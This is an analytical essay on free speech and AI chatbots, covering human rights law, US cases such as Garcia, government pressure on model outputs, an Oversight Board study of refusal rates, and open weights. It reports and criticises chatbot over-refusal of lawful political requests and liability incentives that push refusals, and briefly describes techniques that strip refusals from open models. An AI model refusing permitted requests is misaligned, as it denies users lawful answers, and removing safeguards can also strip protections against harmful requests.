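Whether the rule passes the third stage depends on the penalty. If a chatbot answers a million questions about voting and gets one in a thousand wrong, a company that fears a heavy fine for each error may refuse to answer any of them. The rule would then prevent 1,000 wrong answers but withhold 999,000 right ones, so a version with automatic heavy fines would probably fail. A milder version could require providers to link to the election authority and correct an error within hours of a warning, with fines only for those who ignore the warning. That would probably pass if it exempted fiction and teaching examples.

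Suppose the state forbids chatbots to contradict a national commission's account of a massacre. The rule could pass the first stage if the account is public and detailed, though a ban on "distorting history" would be too vague. At the second stage, the government could not rely on the honour of the state, which is not a listed aim. It would have to argue that the rule protects survivors' rights or public order.

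The rule fails at the third stage. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, stated in 2011 that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with it. In 1996, however, the Committee had found that France did not violate the Covenant by convicting Robert Faurisson, who denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to murder Jews. It reasoned that his statements, in context, tended to strengthen antisemitism. A state can therefore act against denial that stirs up hatred of survivors, and Article 20 of the Covenant requires it to prohibit incitement. But a rule that protects every detail of an official account would also stop a historian from asking about new evidence. Suppressing a private answer to one person is also harder to justify, because such an answer usually spreads less than a broadcast.

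### Why American law differs

The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not list aims that justify restricting speech. American courts presume that a rule restricting speech because of its content is unconstitutional, unless the speech belongs to one of a few traditional exceptions, such as fraud, defamation or incitement to imminent crime. For other speech, the government usually has to show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means, and courts almost always strike down rules that target a particular viewpoint.

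The two systems could treat the polling date similarly. In 2018 the US Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. The requirement of intent is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may give the wrong date simply because its information is out of date. The two systems differ more on the massacre. American courts would protect much hateful denial that other countries punish, and the United States ratified the Covenant with a reservation that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech the Constitution protects.

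The Constitution limits what an international body could achieve through American law. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that a treaty cannot give the government powers that the Bill of Rights denies it. So Congress could not enforce a rule that unconstitutionally restricts viewpoints just because the United States had joined the body that wrote it. The Constitution would not stop an American company from choosing to apply a foreign rule to all its users.

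### Whose freedom is at stake

The developer, the user and the wider public can each have an interest in what a chatbot says. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Corbin Barthold of the American think tank TechFreedom defends the developer's claim. He argues that companies select training data, set goals for their models and build filters, much as editors choose what to print. The Supreme Court has protected editorial choices by newspapers, parade organisers and social media companies.

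The comparison is strongest for choices developers make deliberately, such as how a model should discuss abortion, and weaker for a sentence that nobody at the company expected or wanted. An August 2026 ruling on social media suggests another limit. Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting algorithmic feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he reasoned that the feeds mostly reflect users' interests and carry users' speech, so they do not express the platforms' own views. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user types, though the developer's model writes the words.

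A developer also has free speech rights as a company. The US government tried to stop federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic after the company insisted on contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures and found that they looked like retaliation for Anthropic's public stance (Brown, 2026, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*). The order protects what Anthropic said about its model but does not decide whether Claude's answers are protected speech.

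A user can have a First Amendment claim to receive a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which Barthold cites, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign political propaganda only to people who asked for it. The senders included foreign governments, which had no First Amendment rights, but Americans had a right to receive the material. The user's claim is against government interference and does not oblige any company to supply an answer.

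The public has an interest in being able to find and compare many sources, even if some people never use a chatbot. People can also be harmed by what a chatbot tells others about them. In July 2026 a Delaware court let the conservative commentator Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google go ahead over AI outputs that allegedly accused him of rape and other crimes. Google did not claim the statements were true. Starbuck relied partly on an output from Google's AI that put the number of people who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that this figure was unreliable, but the judge would not assume so at that early stage, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). She found that Starbuck had alleged enough to show publication to other people. Courts can therefore treat an output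 as published words and still hold a company responsible for it, since free speech has never fully protected defamation.

### What the court decided in Garcia

People cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* more than any other case on whether chatbot output is speech, and they often overstate what it decided. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI platform. The company argued that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech whatever its source. Garcia's lawyers replied that words are not speech unless a person means to communicate something by them. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) reports that her lawyers cited a 1980s case in which an appeal court refused to consider the free-speech rights of Blackie the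 Talking Cat. A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, TLPC, supported Garcia and added that copyright law also denies protection to work that no human created.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit continue. She found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported. She left the question open until the court had more evidence, rather than ruling that chatbot output is unprotected.

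Conway also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as the defects, such as a missing age check, lay in the app and not in the ideas it expressed. The legal blogger Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this division illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. He also thought it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. His second point is persuasive, but the first goes too far. A court can often assess a missing age check without judging what the app says, though it could not assess a complaint that a character was too affectionate that way.

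FIRE (2025) filed a brief in support of an early appeal. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement left Conway's question unanswered, and her order does not bind other courts. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

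Lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University may test how far free speech protects AI companies. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI answers that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company again asked the court to dismiss the claims in late November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

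In the closest older case, a federal appeal court ruled that two people could not hold an encyclopedia's publisher liable after they relied on the book to identify wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. FIRE uses the case to argue that broad liability would make AI developers block whole subjects, because they cannot review every answer in advance as a publisher can review a book. That is a serious risk for useful medical or practical advice. But unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same page, a chatbot can keep helping someone who has just described a plan to hurt people. A court could hold a developer liable for that help without making developers liable for every factual error.

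### Publishing research and model weights

A rule against publishing research raises a different problem, because the speaker is plainly human and the authority acts before anyone has read the work. Lawyers in the United States call this prior restraint, and courts there rarely allow it.

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program and a paper about it. US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so he needed a government licence to publish the program online. He sued in 1995. The following year a judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 an appeal panel ruled by two votes to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed too little review by courts. The panel left open whether the same protection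 covered object code, the version that a machine runs. The full appeal court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not a binding precedent.

A paper on a new training method is at least as clearly speech as Bernstein's source code. Weights are harder to classify. Nobody reads billions of numbers as an argument, and most people download weights to run a model, so they resemble object code, but researchers also study them to learn how models work. Even if weights are speech, courts might apply a milder test to a rule aimed at what they do when someone runs them. An appeal court did this in 2001 for a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

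*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best precedent for restricting dangerous knowledge. The Progressive, an American magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than wrongly restricting the freedom to publish. During the appeal, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped its case before the appeal court had ruled on the judge's decision, and the magazine published the article that November.

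The judge's reasoning might support a ban on publishing a tested recipe for a pathogen, where the information is specific and the possible harm extreme. It gives much less support to the draft treaty's ban on publishing methods that make AI training cheaper, since those methods have many lawful uses and could lead to a catastrophe only through many further steps. Under Article 19, a government would also have to show that a milder measure, such as sharing the details only with vetted researchers, would not work. As the end of the case showed, restraining one publisher achieves little once somebody else has released the same thing, and this applies to model weights too.

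### The dispute over an agency for AI

The argument that an international AI body would threaten free speech dates back at least to April 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine-learning company, and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency in their Economist article *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. They wanted governments, large technology companies, non-profits, academics and the public to support it.

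Marcus and Reuel gave three examples of the agency's work. It could develop ways to audit chatbots for bias when employers use them to assess job candidates. It could convene experts and build tools against misinformation, including tools to measure how much there was and how much came from AI. As part of that work, it could consider how governments might penalise people who spread falsehoods widely. It could also give quick advice about new systems in which AI agents control other agents. Marcus and Reuel suggested two precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections, and the gentler International Civil Aviation Organization, but did not choose between them.

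The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank in the United States, replied with *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*. Its main argument has five steps:

1. The agency's experts would advise on what counts as misinformation and how to penalise it.
2. Governments would impose the penalties.
3. A government that wanted to silence someone could cite the experts as an independent authority.
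4. Experts who have power eventually abuse it.
5. The agency would therefore make censorship easier.

The first step overstates the proposal a little, because asking how to penalise misinformation is not the same as deciding which statements are false. But any penalty requires a definition, and so does any count of false statements. Garay and González Mama object to calling AI errors "misinformation" or "disinformation" because they think both words imply an intent to mislead. Many writers also use "misinformation" for honest mistakes, so a penalty could depend heavily on the definition that experts chose.

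The third step is the most convincing. Governments already restrict speech without international help. According to FIRE, Google limited what its chatbot Gemini would say about Prime Minister Narendra Modi for much of 2024, after India's government accused the company of breaking the law. An agency's approval would matter more in countries with independent courts. Under Article 19, a government must prove that a restriction is necessary, and a finding from neutral experts could help it do so.

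Experts could also make censorship harder to justify. FIRE, citing work from the Alan Turing Institute, Princeton and the EU, reports that researchers found no sign that deepfakes had changed the results of the 2024 elections in places such as the United States, Europe and India. An agency that published similar findings would weaken the case for new restrictions, but a government could ignore those findings and still use the agency's definition of misinformation.

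The first step depends entirely on the misinformation task, because without it the agency would have no official view on which statements are false for a minister to cite. The second step would then concern penalties for breaking other rules, such as those against unauthorised access to computers.

The Reason Foundation also raises objections that do not depend on misinformation. It doubts that anyone can represent "society at large", and worries that governments and large companies would dominate. Both concerns apply to almost any international body, including one that inspects only data centres. Its claim that experts always abuse power has less support. Its example, an American "Disinformation Governance Board", closed soon after the Biden administration proposed it, before anyone could see how its experts would behave. That case may show that public opposition can stop such a body, though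 an international agency could be harder to stop because no single country's voters could end it.

It also argues that AI has too many users and purposes for inspectors to cover, and that a government that tried would have to monitor how everyone uses AI. This objection is strong against policing use but much weaker against inspecting a few frontier developers. It regains some force if inspectors have to scan users' requests to detect banned research, as one mechanism in Scher's catalogue would require.

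Removing the word "misinformation" from the agency's tasks would still leave the bias task, which could also involve judging speech. Auditors can test a hiring tool by changing only the candidate's name and checking whether the recommendation changes. This tests a decision and does not require a view on politics. But the same auditors could be asked whether a chatbot's answers about immigration are biased, which would require them to decide what a balanced answer looks like.

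## How an international body could change what models say

An international body that audited chatbots for bias could change their answers only by influencing the developers or a government that can give them orders. Several governments already press developers to change what their chatbots say.

### What governments already demand

China has the most explicit rules. Article 4 of its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical thresholds for these duties. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse at most 5% of a second sample, which covers subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by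 having its model refuse to discuss China at all.

India relies more on orders and deadlines. Its dispute with Google over Gemini began in February 2024, when the chatbot told users that some experts had described the prime minister's policies as fascist. The government then issued an advisory that required companies to get approval before launching AI models, according to *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026). The government dropped the requirement two weeks later.

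Since February 2026, Indian rules have required platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of a government notice, down from 36. A company can rarely check in that time whether a notice is justified. Anzabi objects that the rule treats satire and journalism like harmful material. The rule applies to content on platforms, not to a chatbot's private replies.

Article 299 of Turkey's penal code punishes insults to the president with up to four years in prison. In July 2025 a Turkish court, citing public order, blocked content from xAI's chatbot Grok that the court considered insulting to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The order applied to answers Grok had already given. To avoid another such order, a developer has to train its model or filter the model's output in advance, and may block more than the court would.

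The dispute in the EU is about broad wording in two laws. Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk to include negative effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to very large platforms and search engines, adds effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Anzabi thinks these provisions are broad enough to restrict speech, and notes that national regulators have already criticised chatbots for "biased" political answers. But freedom of expression is also a fundamental right, so the same words could support a complaint that a model refuses too much. The European Commission has not yet published a decision showing which reading it prefers.

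The United States uses its purchasing power and consumer law to influence what models say. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", so its definition of neutrality favours one side of a political argument.

A second order, in December 2025, led to the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The company might avoid the problem by being truthful about the model's aims. The FTC accuses Colorado of pushing companies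 to alter outputs to serve the state's ideology. In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert replies that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. Officials enforcing the policy would also need a view of what the undistorted answer was.

### A test of ten models

These rules apply within national borders, but their effects may spread further. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten models to criticise governments and leaders. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), published in July, compares requests about two groups:

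- Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities;
- Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

In each place the researchers chose four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution and the government in general. They put seven requests to every model. Two asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

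The researchers repeated each request five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, and got 13,524 usable answers. They wrote only in English and connected from Australia, where all this criticism is legal. They counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral.

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive group and 34% of those about the restrictive group. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

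The averages also conceal large differences between models. The Board's text gives rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

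The study's separate table on Taiwan contradicts the permissive rates for several of these models. The table's labels are probably wrong, because its figures match the text if the models are listed alphabetically instead of in the order shown.

The gap disappeared for the other requests. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused 94% of the requests involving violence for the permissive group and 92% for the restrictive one. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments. But they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, and 57% of the 232 answers that did so mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of such answers about the permissive group.

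### What might explain the refusals

The Board states that it "cannot determine the cause" of the gap. Training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Some refusals mentioned national law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to make a flyer about Thailand's king, citing laws against insulting the monarchy. But a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, and the Board found that some models cited general policies against criticising world leaders but did not apply them when asked about Donald Trump or King Charles. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, thinks poor checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship (Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*).

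A simple legal explanation does not fit the details well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced all five flyers criticising Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Models may be responding to how sensitive a subject appears, or to the danger protesters face. Caution about that danger makes some sense when the user is in Riyadh, but very little when the user is in Brisbane.

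Another explanation is training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies to argue that governments already influence models by controlling the media that models learn from. Chinese state-linked text appears in training data, and chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. The researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries, but no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that people generally do not consider it one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition (Tang, 2026, in *Meta Oversight Board study*).

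This research shows that a government can affect a foreign model without contacting the company that made it. It cannot by itself explain the Board's results, because the Board used only English and mostly measured refusals. The Board's study also covered a small set of requests, sent through developers' interfaces rather than consumer apps, and companies have since replaced many of the models it tested.

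*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) scored six jurisdictions on how well their laws protect free expression in generative AI. The United States came first with 93.8%, followed by the EU (91.3%), Brazil (85.8%), South Korea (70.0%), India (58.5%) and China (12.0%). The paper criticised the EU for broad hate-speech rules and poorly defined systemic risks. Such scores depend heavily on the choice of test, and the researchers work mainly at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for wide protection of speech.

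They also ranked eight models, with Grok 4 first at 65.2% and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, last at 21.9%. But only 16 of the 66 available points depended on how each model answered 64 contentious requests. The rest covered matters such as company policies, openness and transparency. DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both earned 12.8 points for their answers, although GPT-5 scored almost twice as many points overall. Llama 4 earned 15.2 for its answers, yet Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the Board's requests about restrictive countries. A model can therefore seem open on topics such as abortion or colonialism and still refuse other requests, such as mocking a king.

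### From safety to "information integrity"

A global body could add to these pressures in five ways. One is mandate creep, when an institution's work expands beyond its original purpose. Suppose governments create a body to study cyberattacks and loss of control. Its scientists add misleading content to their list of risks, members ask them to measure it, and the measurements lead to advice on how developers should train models. The body could end up recommending content rules even though its founders never agreed to give it that role.

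UN documents already contain language that an international body could use to change what models say. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that persuasive AI content contributes to "a gradual erosion of information integrity", which can weaken the "shared reality" that public trust requires. Its summary also covers cyberattacks and AI systems that violate instructions. According to ITU's *Information Integrity*, the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, calls on companies to build safeguards into "artificial intelligence model training processes" against harms such as hate speech and discrimination.

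The Compact is not binding, and Anzabi points out that it commits governments to protect free expression while they address these harms. DFAT's *Global declaration on information integrity online* reproduces an earlier declaration by a group of governments, which presents reliable and diverse information as supporting open debate. The phrase "information integrity" is vague enough for governments with opposite aims to endorse, though it does not have to mean censorship.

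The Sociable's hostile article *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026) claims that the UN uses the phrase to promote its own narratives, but offers little proof. Its complaint about the panel's evidence is more specific. The panel wrote that AI deepfakes had "heavily influenced" elections and linked to an article that, according to The Sociable, had found no measurable effect on results. An overstatement like this could help a government justify a ban.

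Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, told reporters that regulators should address the "persuasion and manipulation machinery" instead of policing individual pieces of content. That distinction works fairly well for a social media feed, where a regulator can examine how software ranks posts without judging each one. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which persuades largely through the text it generates.

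For this route, a body needs only the power to inform or recommend, as long as governments or companies follow its advice. A founding treaty would block the route if it limited the body to a fixed list of hazards that members could extend only by ratifying an amendment. The UN panel has no such list, since its remit covers the risks and effects of non-military AI in general.

### Tests that reward refusal

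An international body could change what models say through shared test methods, even though these seem like the least political work it could do. Suppose it publishes 1,000 dangerous requests and scores models by how many they refuse. Regulators and large customers start to ask for the score, and developers train their models to improve it. The models then learn to refuse harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones.

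An invented example shows the size of the problem. Model A refuses 99% of dangerous requests and 20% of harmless ones on the same subjects. Model B refuses 97% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. If only dangerous requests count, A scores higher. If users ask 100,000 questions on these subjects, of which 1,000 are dangerous, A gives 10 dangerous answers and B gives 30, but A refuses 19,800 harmless questions and B only 990. Choosing A therefore prevents 20 dangerous answers but adds 18,810 mistaken refusals. That might be worthwhile if the dangerous answers are instructions for making a pathogen, but hardly if they are rude jokes about a minister.

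An international body would need only the power to publish test results to change what models say, and the existing network of AI safety institutes already has that power. Testers could prevent this by also scoring how models respond to harmless requests and publishing both results. But China's standard tests both kinds of request, which shows that the method protects only the subjects its designers want models to discuss. For cyberattacks and pathogens, testers could instead measure how much a model helps an attacker, which matters more than how often it refuses requests.

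A test that penalised every refusal would favour models that also comply with harmful requests. Grok 4 Fast made every protest flyer the Board requested, but it also wrote 35% of the requested limericks depicting or endorsing violence against the authorities.

### Certificates that open markets

An international certificate could affect speech much more directly if countries admitted only certified models, because developers would change their models to meet the body's conditions. If those conditions included "responsible" treatment of political subjects, they would work as content rules. France's president has already suggested tying market access to a set of principles, and the American purchasing order applies a milder form of the same pressure.

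The effect on other countries would depend on whether the developer complied by adding a filter or by changing the model's training. Social media companies often block a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere, and a developer can do something similar with a filter on a hosted model. Changing the training for only one market would be more expensive, so the developer might sell everyone the version that satisfied the strictest large customer.

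This route requires the certifying body and the governments that control the markets to jointly hold power on the "permit" rung. Members could block this route by limiting the certificate to listed capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. National courts could strike down content conditions, and a company could stay out of a small market, but neither would help much if the market were very large and its courts were weak.

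### Bargaining over the wording

An international body needs China's consent to inspect Chinese laboratories, and China can ask for something in return. Democratic governments might accept a vague sentence about "social stability" in exchange for a firm one about inspections. China could then cite the sentence about stability when it restricts a chatbot at home, and a foreign developer might treat that sentence as an international norm.

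China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, refers to "public good" and "safety". Anzabi argues that China is using international forums to promote its domestic approach, which requires loyalty to state ideology. Governments that are not authoritarian also use vague language. The New Delhi Declaration, which more than 90 countries and organisations endorsed at India's AI summit in 2026, described AI's purpose as "social good" without attaching any rights standard.

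This route doesn't require the body to have power over companies. A state only needs a vote that others want or a signature they need. A democratic member can use the same leverage to refuse the sentence. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that human rights were among the recurring themes at the UN's Global Dialogue in July, which 163 countries attended. A club of like-minded countries could avoid this bargain, but it would lose the chance to inspect laboratories in countries that stayed outside.

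### Refusals that avoid liability

Companies can restrict speech more than any government has asked them to. An international body might publish a standard of care for chatbots, after which national courts treat a breach as evidence of negligence. The company then compares the small profit from an answer with the possible penalty. It will refuse if

chance that the answer is unlawful × penalty > profit from answering.

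If an answer earns one cent and an unlawful answer costs €10,000, the company is better off refusing whenever the chance of breaking the law exceeds one in a million. It would refuse even if it were 99.999% sure that the answer was lawful. The user who receives no answer also loses something, but the company does not bear that loss.

The body could lead companies to make their models too cautious merely by recommending a standard, as long as national law penalised companies that didn't meet it. Legislators could prevent this by punishing companies only when they ignore a known fault, or by exempting lawful political speech. They could also discourage mistaken refusals, for example by counting them against a company in public tests. These safeguards would do little in a country whose government wants companies to be cautious.

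### A wider channel or a common restraint

All the national rules and refusals described here arose without a global AI agency. They are good evidence that governments try to shape what models say and sometimes succeed, but they do not show that a new body would make this worse.

Opponents infer that an international body would change what models say. A Turkish court can block Grok's answers in Turkey but has no authority over what Grok tells someone in Brazil. An international standard that Turkey had helped to write might influence Grok's answers in both countries. Supporters answer that common rules could protect companies from demands to block answers. Anzabi wants the UN to apply the Article 19 test to any rule on AI content, and cites as a model a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which already sets a similar test for limits on rights. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of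 governments, has also called for the UN process to follow human rights law, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*.

India and Turkey were already bound by Article 19 when they adopted the measures described above. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, and all three countries joined in adopting the UNESCO recommendation. Common rules that nobody can enforce have therefore restrained these governments very little, which is a problem for supporters. The opponents' evidence is also incomplete, because none of these studies traces a refusal to a UN document.

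Repeating the Board's requests in several languages, before and after an international body issued a standard, would give better evidence. If refusals to criticise governments rose by 12 percentage points among developers that adopted the standard and by 4 points among similar developers that did not, about 8 points of the rise might be due to the standard. Opponents' case would be stronger if the extra refusals mostly protected the body's own members and company records showed that those governments had asked for them. Supporters would need cases in which a company or court used the common rules to reject a government's demand, and the government gave way.

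Researchers could begin with the EU. The Board collected its answers in March 2026, about four months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Researchers could run new tests inside and outside the EU to see whether models have since become more reluctant to discuss politics, though they would have to separate the law's effect from ordinary changes between model versions.

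## Open weights and distributed training

Whatever an international body persuades a developer to change, someone who has already downloaded the weights can keep the old version, remove its filters or retrain it. Many people who distrust central control therefore want AI to be "decentralised", by which they may mean any of four things:

- several independent laboratories build frontier models;
- developers publish open weights;
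- computers in many places train one model together, an approach called distributed training;
- several governments each write their own rules.

Open weights and distributed training are separate choices. In September 2025 Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded, open-weight model that they had trained on a single supercomputer. Google spread the training of the largest version of its first Gemini model over several data centres and kept the weights private. Open weights give outsiders control over a finished model, while distributed training only changes where the work happens, and one company may own every site.

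### What users gain from open weights

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to check a model. Users of a hosted chatbot can only send it requests and read the answers, but researchers with the weights can study the model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern inside DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and linked it to agreement with the Chinese government. The paper then tested the models on 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan, strengthening or weakening the pattern across 17 settings. Another AI model rated how closely each answer followed the official line.

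*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracing how a bias arose requires a model's training data as well as its weights, and developers of open models often keep that data private. Expert scrutiny does not strictly require published weights, since the European Commission can already demand access to those of a closed model. But publication lets people check a model without being chosen by a company or a government. It also lets researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them.

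Users can also adapt an open model to their own language and values, whereas the developer of a closed model alone decides what it should refuse. A hospital or a language community can train an open model further on its own texts without sending them to a foreign company. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the European think tank CFG.

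Adapting a model takes skill and can go wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A government could also use open weights to train a model to praise its leaders. Open weights let more people decide how a model behaves, but those people may not represent the community that uses it.

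Open models are often cheap to run as well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices while testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

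These figures use the developers' advertised prices. An organisation that runs the weights itself has to pay for hardware and engineers. CFG notes that such an organisation also has to replace the safety tools and compliance systems that closed providers offer. Low prices make the models more affordable for attackers as well as legitimate users.

### Can users remove political refusals?

Chinese rules require chatbots to avoid or slant certain subjects, so open Chinese models are a good test of whether open weights let users undo censorship. Skilled users can remove at least some refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a technique that reduced political refusals in one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models while maintaining 99% safety performance on JailbreakBench, a test that uses harmful requests. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1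 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

But refusals are only part of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 led to an error or an empty answer. More often, the model left out critical material or adopted the government's framing. Removing refusals would not restore what such answers omit, and a reader may not notice that anything is missing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 also persists across languages and carries over to smaller models that developers train on its output.

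Models from other countries also leave out information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the UN's six official languages. They found refusals or omissions across all three groups, mostly tailored to each developer's home audience. Users may therefore learn more by comparing models from several countries than by removing the refusals from a single model.

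Open weights offer better protection against a court or ministry that wants to block answers. A Turkish judge can order a company to filter its chatbot, but cannot easily reach a copy on somebody's own computer. The best open models are too large for most home computers. However, in August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

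These studies show what users can do, but not how many run modified versions. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app still gets the company's version.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US directive of June 2026 is a recent example of the danger of relying on one supplier. Anthropic received it on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models and gave no details of the security concern.

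Anthropic's suspension of both models for all users lasted 18 days by Biometric Update's count, which runs to 30 June, when the US government lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

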